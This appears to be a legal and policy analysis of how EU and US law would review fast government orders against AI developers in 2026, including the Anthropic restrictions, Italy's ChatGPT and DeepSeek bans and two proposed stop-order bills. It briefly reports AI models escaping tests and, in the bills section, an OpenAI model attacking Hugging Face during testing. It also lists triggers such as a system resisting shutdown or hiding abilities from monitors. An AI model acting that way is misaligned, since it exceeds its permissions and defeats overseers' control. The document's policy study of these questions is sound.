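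Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to say a developer puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission will not police testing itself, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed both views from Euronews and added that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

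Scannell has the better argument about the escaped model itself. Under the Act, a developer places a model on the market by supplying it, as part of its business, for distribution or use. A model that breaks into someone's server affects the market, but nobody has supplied it. The virus comparison is a good argument for regulating laboratories, but it does not show that this statute already regulates them. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis published in China, likewise describes a structural gap, because the most dangerous period may come before the duties begin.

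The Commission has a stronger argument about the companies' other models. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell advanced models in the EU, and Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of such models as well as from their sale or use. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model advanced enough to be covered, so some duties apply before release. The Commission can therefore reasonably ask whether the same weak containment affects models that Europeans use, but a fine for the escape alone would be much harder to defend.

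A developer that relied on the exemption and refused to answer could still owe a fine for the refusal if a court later sided with the Commission, even if its safety practices were good.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European authorities restricted chatbots well before they could enforce the AI Act. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets national authorities temporarily limit or ban the use of personal data. According to a recital in the GDPR, such measures should be necessary and proportionate, and the company should have a hearing first.

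#### ChatGPT, 2023

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Besides the leak, it cited four problems:

- OpenAI did not properly tell people how it used their data.
- It had no clear legal basis for training on so much personal information.
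- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

The Garante's president signed the order alone under an urgency rule, without first hearing from OpenAI. OpenAI had 20 days to respond, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day.

On April 11 the Garante listed the conditions for lifting its order, most of them due by April 30. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice, give people ways to object to training and to correct or erase false information, name a proper legal basis, and ask users their age, though it could introduce a fuller age-verification system later. ChatGPT returned on April 28, about four weeks after the block.

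The conditions are the best evidence that a milder measure was available. The Garante could have given OpenAI the same list on March 30, with the same deadline, and threatened a ban if OpenAI did not comply. Only two of the grounds, the leak and the risk to children, were arguably urgent. OpenAI had already fixed the bug behind the leak, so the leak no longer justified a ban, and the risk to children might have justified an immediate age check. The training had taken place long before, and blocking Italian users could not reverse it.

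In the Garante's defense, OpenAI then had no office in the EU, and the authority could not be sure that a letter would get results. The ban produced results within a month. The Garante also published its conditions and gave OpenAI a way to resume service, neither of which Anthropic received when the Commerce Department ordered the restrictions on Fable 5.

#### DeepSeek, 2025

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had suddenly become popular. On January 28, 2025, it asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30 the Garante called the answer completely insufficient, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately,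 and opened an investigation.

This order was easier to justify than the one against ChatGPT, even though it came within two days. The Garante had tried the milder step first, and the companies' denial that the law applied to them made further requests look pointless. Conditions for lifting a ban are also of little use if the company refuses to discuss them. But the order was harder to enforce, because the Garante had few ways to compel a company in China. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but it stayed on the phones of people who had installed it.

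Italy's competition authority later investigated whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot could invent facts. This was a different problem, and the authority took a milder approach, closing the case after the company committed to clearer warnings.

#### The fine on appeal

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue for the period. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide security, and annulled it a year later.

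OpenAI had time to contest the penalty and never had to bear it, but it lost four weeks of service in Italy before any judge considered the ban.

### Would a US-style designation survive?

A European government that wanted to exclude an AI supplier would first argue that EU law does not apply. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The AI Act also leaves national security to governments and exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

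The exclusion is narrower than it looks. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which concerned stored communications data, the Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. In *Commission v Austria* (2018), Austria had ordered passports and other official documents from one printing company, without inviting other bids, to protect sensitive information. The court accepted that aim but ruled against Austria because it had not shown that a competitive tender with confidentiality requirements would fail to protect the information. A government that relies on security to avoid the procurement rules may therefore have to explain why a less restrictive option was inadequate.

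How a designation like Anthropic's would fare depends on which of the US measures a European government copied.

**Excluding the model from military systems** would probably survive a proportionality challenge. The EU's 2009 directive on defense procurement lets a buyer exclude a company that is not reliable enough to rule out risks to national security, and the buyer may rely on secret evidence. A ministry might not need this power, because it could make unrestricted lawful use a condition of the contract and reject any bid that did not accept it.

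Sweden's treatment of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, shows that European judges will uphold a broad exclusion. In 2020 Sweden's telecommunications regulator, advised by the security police and the armed forces, barred Huawei's equipment from important parts of new 5G networks. Swedish courts upheld the decision in 2021 and 2022. But Sweden was concerned that a foreign state might exploit the supplier, and the regulator gave operators more than four years to remove existing equipment, while the Department of War allowed 180 days for Claude.

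A ban across all civilian agencies would be much harder to defend. The EU's general procurement rules list the grounds for excluding a bidder, such as corruption or serious professional misconduct, and require exclusions to be proportionate. The list does not include refusing a contract term that the defense ministry wanted. An agency that runs museums, for example, would struggle to explain why a developer's restrictions on autonomous weapons made its chatbot unsuitable for the agency's work.

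**A ban on contractors' private dealings** would almost certainly fail. Article 52(1) of the Charter requires any limit on rights to have a basis in law, which Hegseth's order lacked. Even a statute would have to pass the necessity test, and a rule covering only military work would protect military systems just as well. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives governments extra freedom to protect their security interests in the arms trade, but they may not use it to distort competition in products that are not specifically military, and Claude is sold to schools and banks as well as armies.

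The developer would usually also be entitled to a hearing. In *ZZ* (2013), a case about a man whom Britain had refused entry for security reasons, the Court of Justice held that a government must normally disclose the essence of its grounds, even if it has good reason to keep its evidence secret. A European judge would probably have wanted Anthropic to see, before the designation took effect, the claim that it could switch off Claude during an operation.

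Developers from some countries could not rely on these rules. In *Kolin* (2024), a case about a Turkish construction company, the Court of Justice held that bidders from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU have no right to equal treatment in EU tenders. A Chinese developer would be in a weaker position than Anthropic, because China has no such agreement and the United States has one that covers many contracts.

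If a measure falls outside EU law, the developer can still rely on the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, including the strict necessity test in Article 15 if the government declares an emergency. German courts would apply a full proportionality test under the constitution, but they would probably still let the army decide which software soldiers can trust.

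## Do these rules help or hinder fast action on safety?

US and European law both let officials act first in a real emergency. Otherwise, officials often have to give reasons, consider milder measures or hear the developer before they act, and each step takes time. If a model is about to cause a disaster, the delay could lead to deaths. But the same steps could also stop officials who have misunderstood a model from ruining a company needlessly.

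### The case that they hinder

The argument against the rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments may need to act on a serious AI risk before anyone can prove it.
2. Ruling out milder measures and hearing the developer require evidence and time.
3. Some of the harms that could happen in the meantime are irreversible.
4. The rules will therefore sometimes make a government act too late.

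Mark and Scher support the first premise with two historical examples. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and Congress reformed financial regulation only after unemployment reached 10 percent in the Great Recession. Mark and Scher argue that a government may be unable to learn this way from a disaster caused by an AI system more intelligent than people, because the government might not recover from the first one.

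There is good reason to act on incomplete evidence about AI risks, and most of these rules already allow it. EU judges accept it under the precautionary principle, and US judges usually defer to officials' predictions about security. A necessity test requires officials to compare the available measures using the evidence they have, but not to prove that a disaster will happen. Strict scrutiny is the main exception, because the government must prove that milder measures would fail. If a court applied it to an order about a model's answers, incomplete evidence would be a serious problem for the government.

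The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days, support the second premise. If the Commerce Department had first given Anthropic ten working days to reply, as EU product rules normally require, Fable 5 would have stayed online until about June 26. The 30-day notice period in § 4713 would have been longer than the restrictions themselves. If the danger was real, either notice period would have defeated the purpose of the restrictions.

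But notice can be much shorter than that. An official could send the developer the evidence in the morning and demand a reply by the next evening. Asking the developer is also often the fastest way to find out whether a milder measure would work. If even a day is too long, the official can issue a temporary order and hold the hearing while it is in force.

The third premise is clearly true of published model weights, and it can also be true of research. Mark and Scher describe how physicists in the United States, encouraged by Leo Szilard, withheld findings early in the Second World War that could have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Publishing it might have corrected German scientists, who got the same measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

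Irreversible harm is a strong reason to act before a hearing, but a weaker reason for a permanent ban. If a developer plans to publish its model weights on Friday, the government can order it to wait two weeks and hear its objections during that time. A mistaken order would delay the developer by two weeks. The government has to learn of the plan before Friday, but that depends more on reporting duties and intelligence than on hearing rights. If the weights are already public, a harsh order is no better than a mild one at retrieving them.

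The rules may still make officials hesitate. An official who has to sign a written finding and expects a lawsuit may wait for better evidence, or abandon an order that a court would have upheld. Nobody knows how often this happens, because orders that officials never issue don't reach court.

### The time it takes to write regulations

Mark and Scher mainly worry about a different kind of delay. They study approval regulation, which would require developers to get the government's permission to train or release certain models, and research classification, which would make some AI findings secret. Classification would work much like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes nuclear weapons research "born secret" even when private scientists produce it. Classification raises free-speech problems, and Mark and Scher also expect it to be hard to enforce because AI development needs fewer scarce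 materials than bomb-making.

In their view, no agency has the power to adopt either policy. The major questions doctrine would require Congress to grant such a power clearly, and Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defense, not to keep products off the market. Even with a new statute, an agency would have to write detailed regulations, and the usual procedure is slow:

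- The White House office that reviews regulations can take up to 90 days over a significant proposal.
- The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 if the proposal is complex.
- The White House office can take up to another 90 days over the final version.
- An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies needs separate approval. Mark and Scher say this can take 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268.

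With a 60-day comment period, the first three steps can take 240 days, plus the time to draft the regulation and answer comments. A safety test written for one generation of models could be out of date before it took effect. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI regulators from all of these requirements. Agencies can already skip public comment if they have "good cause". In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), for example, the D.C. Circuit held that the government had good cause when it issued security rules on pilots' certificates more than a year after the September 11 attacks.

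These figures support writing the regulations early, but they are a poor argument against hearings or a necessity test because they measure how long it takes to make a general regulation. An order to one developer needs no public comment, as the Commerce Department's June letter showed. But without up-to-date regulations, officials have no agreed thresholds or list of milder measures, so in a crisis they are more likely to use whatever blunt power they have. Exempting regulations from public comment would remove the stage at which outside experts propose less burdensome rules. Congress could reduce this loss by letting a regulation take effect immediately and requiring the agency to consider comments afterwards.

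For orders against individual companies, Mark and Scher largely accept the ordinary requirements of due process. They rely on *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. But in *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the Court let Massachusetts suspend the license of a driver who had refused a breath test and hold the hearing afterwards. The difference makes sense because an official can easily verify a refusal, while fault for an accident is often disputed. Similarly, an AI regulator would have a stronger case for acting before a hearing against a developer that refused a safety evaluation than against one whose responsibility for an incident was unclear.

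Mark and Scher recommend that a statute specify exactly when a developer becomes entitled to a license, and that licenses expire unless the agency renews them. They also advise regulators to document why they treat one developer worse than another, which would help a court check for favoritism. Expiring licenses are riskier, because the government could avoid giving hearings by issuing short licenses and declining to renew them.

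### The case that they help

Defenders of the rules can argue that they make safety measures more accurate and durable. Officials make technical mistakes about new technology, such as the Department of War's belief that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models, and a developer can often correct these mistakes within days. A fast order based on a mistake may protect nobody and distract officials from the real danger.

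In Anthropic's case, though, the correction changed the government's reasons but not its decision. A developer also has a reason to play down risks, and an agency with few AI experts may not be able to tell an honest correction from a misleading one. Hearings will therefore be much more useful if someone with technical knowledge and no stake in the outcome takes part.

Written reasons also help people judge whether officials are acting for safety. Transformer argued that truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight, but that the June order followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Given the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about the model or wanted to crush a company they disliked. Such doubts are bad for safety because developers and the public may distrust the next order even if it is sound.

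Officials can learn to write better reasons. A more careful official would have left the complaints about Anthropic's public statements out of the March memorandum, but would still have needed a technical explanation that matched the evidence. Faking such an explanation is harder than leaving out the complaints.

Another argument is that narrow orders do better in court. If Hegseth had imposed only the § 4713 exclusion, he would have kept everything that survived and avoided much of the litigation. But that exclusion survived under a broader statute and without a prior hearing, so it is weak evidence that careful procedure helps. The June withdrawal was much broader and ended before any judge ruled on it.

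#### Whether developers keep sharing information

Governments depend on developers to tell them about risks. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, and many other leading developers agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). Loesel, an analyst at a free-market think tank, thinks this voluntary testing is enough. He warns that any government power to approve releases will become a political tool, as happened in China after regulators began requiring companies to register their algorithms.

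The Center is part of the Commerce Department, which also issued the June order. A developer has good reason to cooperate with testing if it expects a bad result to lead to a request for repairs, but it may prefer to test less if it expects an immediate ban. The June order apparently followed a report by Amazon researchers, so an outside company that finds another weakness may also hesitate to tell the government.

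Anthropic's conduct in 2026 does not fit this prediction well. According to the Northern District of California, the company briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before the model's limited release in April, a month after suing the government, and later gave government partners access. After the June withdrawal, it promised more cooperation. Fear can evidently lead companies to cooperate too. Congress could also make incident reports compulsory.

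Forcing developers to disclose information works less well when they have to look for it, or when it consists of doubts. In January, Amodei emailed the Department a detailed explanation of why Anthropic wanted limits on Claude, based on its "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A government concerned about safety should want more emails like that. A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic might send fewer, and the government could not easily use a reporting law to detect what was being held back.

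### How long the 2026 actions took

The government imposed its measures against Anthropic much faster than any court reviewed them.

| Action | Time to impose | First court ruling | Final ruling by that court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public directives, February 27 | 3 days after Hegseth's threat | After 27 days: blocked | After 181 days: unlawful |
| § 3252 designation, March 3 | 7 days after the threat | After 23 days: blocked | After 177 days: unlawful |
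| § 4713 exclusion, March 3 | 7 days after the threat | After 36 days: left in force | After 206 days: upheld |
| Export restrictions, June 12 | 3 days after the models' release | None in the 18 days they lasted | None |

The first rulings took three to nine times as long as the actions. The D.C. Circuit expedited its case but did not decide it until late September. Even the quickest ruling came after the measures had begun to affect Anthropic's business. The Northern District of California found that many defense contractors were already looking to end their reliance on Claude before the March injunction. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

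None of these cases shows the rules delaying a safety measure. Hegseth signed the designations one day after Michael finished his memorandum, and neither the Department of War nor the Commerce Department held a hearing first. Because there were no prior hearings, the cases also cannot show that one would have been quick or harmless. Judging that would require cases in which officials gave notice before acting, or waited too long and regretted it.

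Four actions are also too few to establish a pattern. They all concern one company and one administration, and three arose from the same dispute. Anthropic could afford to sue in two courts within six days of the designations, but a smaller developer might not be able to. The delays depended on the parties' choices and the judges' schedules as well as the law. Still, the cases show that a promise of later review may be of little use to a developer unless it has a deadline.

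### An invented example: a hearing before or after the order

To see why that deadline matters, suppose an official thinks an AI model is helping criminals and must choose between holding a hearing first and issuing an order immediately.

- If the official waits, the expected cost is (1 − e) × h × d.
- If the official acts first, the expected cost is e × c × r.

Here e is the chance that the order is mistaken, h is the harm a sound order would prevent each day, and d is the number of days until the hearing. A mistaken order costs c per day until a later review ends it after r days.

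Let e be 0.3, h be 10, d be 10 and c be 5, with harms and costs in the same arbitrary units. The expected loss from waiting is 0.7 × 10 × 10 = 70. The expected loss from acting first is 0.3 × 5 × 10 = 15 if the review comes after 10 days, but 0.3 × 5 × 180 = 270 if it comes after 180. The two losses are equal when the review takes about 47 days. With these numbers, the official should act first if the law guarantees a review within a month, and hold the hearing first if review usually takes half a year.

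The official can often do better with a partial measure during the ten days before the hearing. Suppose blocking one kind of request would cut the daily harm from 10 to 3, and the developer would lose 1 a day if the block were mistaken. The expected loss is then (0.7 × 3 × 10) + (0.3 × 1 × 10) = 24. This is much better than doing nothing until the hearing, and better than a full ban unless the ban is reviewed within 16 days.

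The model assumes that the hearing and the later review always reach the right answer. It also assumes that the cost of a mistaken order stops when the review ends it, although customers may never come back. It leaves out the possibility that officials might be more likely to make a mistake if they know they can act without hearing anyone, and that a developer might use the notice period to publish the weights.

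Most importantly, the model omits irreversible harm. Suppose waiting ten days carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that does 1,000,000 units of harm, if the danger is real. This adds 0.7 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 700 to the expected harm from waiting, for a total of 770. The official should then act first even if review takes 180 days. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the total is only 140, and the hearing should again come first unless review would take less than about 93 days. Experts could hardly tell these two probabilities apart for a danger nobody has seen before. An official can therefore justify almost any order by assuming a large enough catastrophe, which is a good reason to require written evidence that one is plausible.

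### Bills with stop-order powers

On July 23, 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills that would let officials stop a dangerous model quickly. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee.

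| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Notice before the order | Required, unless the risk is too imminent | Not required |
| Milder measures | The order can be partial and must describe any available fix | The action must be "proportionate" to the incident |
| Review by officials | A hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | A decision within 5 days, with silence counting as refusal |
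| Expiry | 45 days, then 90-day orders that the Secretary can renew | None |
| Review by a court | Mostly only after a final order | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

#### Preset triggers

If Congress or an agency decides in advance what justifies an order, officials can do much of the thinking about milder measures before a crisis. But it is hard to choose a trigger that allows action early enough without permitting orders too easily.

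The AI Kill Switch Act's trigger often comes too late. Covered incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify until something had gone wrong. The bill also excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that sponsors introduced the bill days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers that attack, while the government could answer that a test is no longer structured once the model has escaped.

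The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An "imminent" catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A Secretary could therefore claim emergency powers over any model with a material chance of contributing to such harm. Congress could fix this by limiting those powers to cases where the harm is likely to occur before a hearing could be held.

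#### Graduated measures

Both bills allow measures milder than a shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one capability or switch users to an earlier version. Such a requirement addresses the kind of practical problem that made Anthropic cut off everyone in June. The Secretary cannot choose a milder measure in an emergency if the developer has no means of carrying it out.

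The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or means of access. It does not require a finding that milder measures are inadequate, and it expressly allows an order even if the developer could fix the problem. But the Secretary must lift any part of the order that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, and has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. This amounts to a necessity test after the order instead of before it, which is a sensible compromise if the danger is urgent. It would work better if the Secretary also had to explain, within a few days, why a partial order was not enough.

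#### Orders that expire

An expiry date makes the government reconsider an order even if the developer never sues. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot simply issue another one on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new written finding. Renewals can become routine, as they have for emergencies under IEEPA, but it is harder to reuse a finding about a particular model than a general statement about a foreign threat. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date, so an order could outlast the incident that justified it.

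#### Fast expert review

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire independent, government-licensed organizations to assess their safety practices. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Because these assessors would already know the developer's models, they could judge a new danger much faster than an agency unfamiliar with them.

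They would be less suited to reviewing an order they had recommended. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it, which is more than Anthropic got in March or June. But the Secretary would also make the final decision and could choose the hearing officer. A small panel of outside experts with security clearances could give a more independent opinion within days. The Secretary could keep the power to decide but be required to explain any disagreement with the panel in writing.

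#### Limits on going to court

The FRONTIER Act would let courts hear only one kind of claim before the Secretary issues a final order: that the Act's emergency power, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A developer that accused the Secretary of punishing its speech might therefore have to wait up to 45 days for a judge to consider the claim. By comparison, Anthropic got its injunction 27 days after the February directives. An exception for retaliation claims would protect critics of the government, but it would also give every developer an incentive to allege retaliation.

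In return, the bill offers developers some protection. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill, and a developer could sue immediately over an action that bypassed it. The Center for American Progress wants protections to apply whichever power the government uses, and would consider letting Congress override a restriction. The bill's protection is narrower because it depends on the government's reason for acting. An official could give another reason, such as foreign espionage, or give none, as Lutnick did in June. The developer would then have to prove the real reason.
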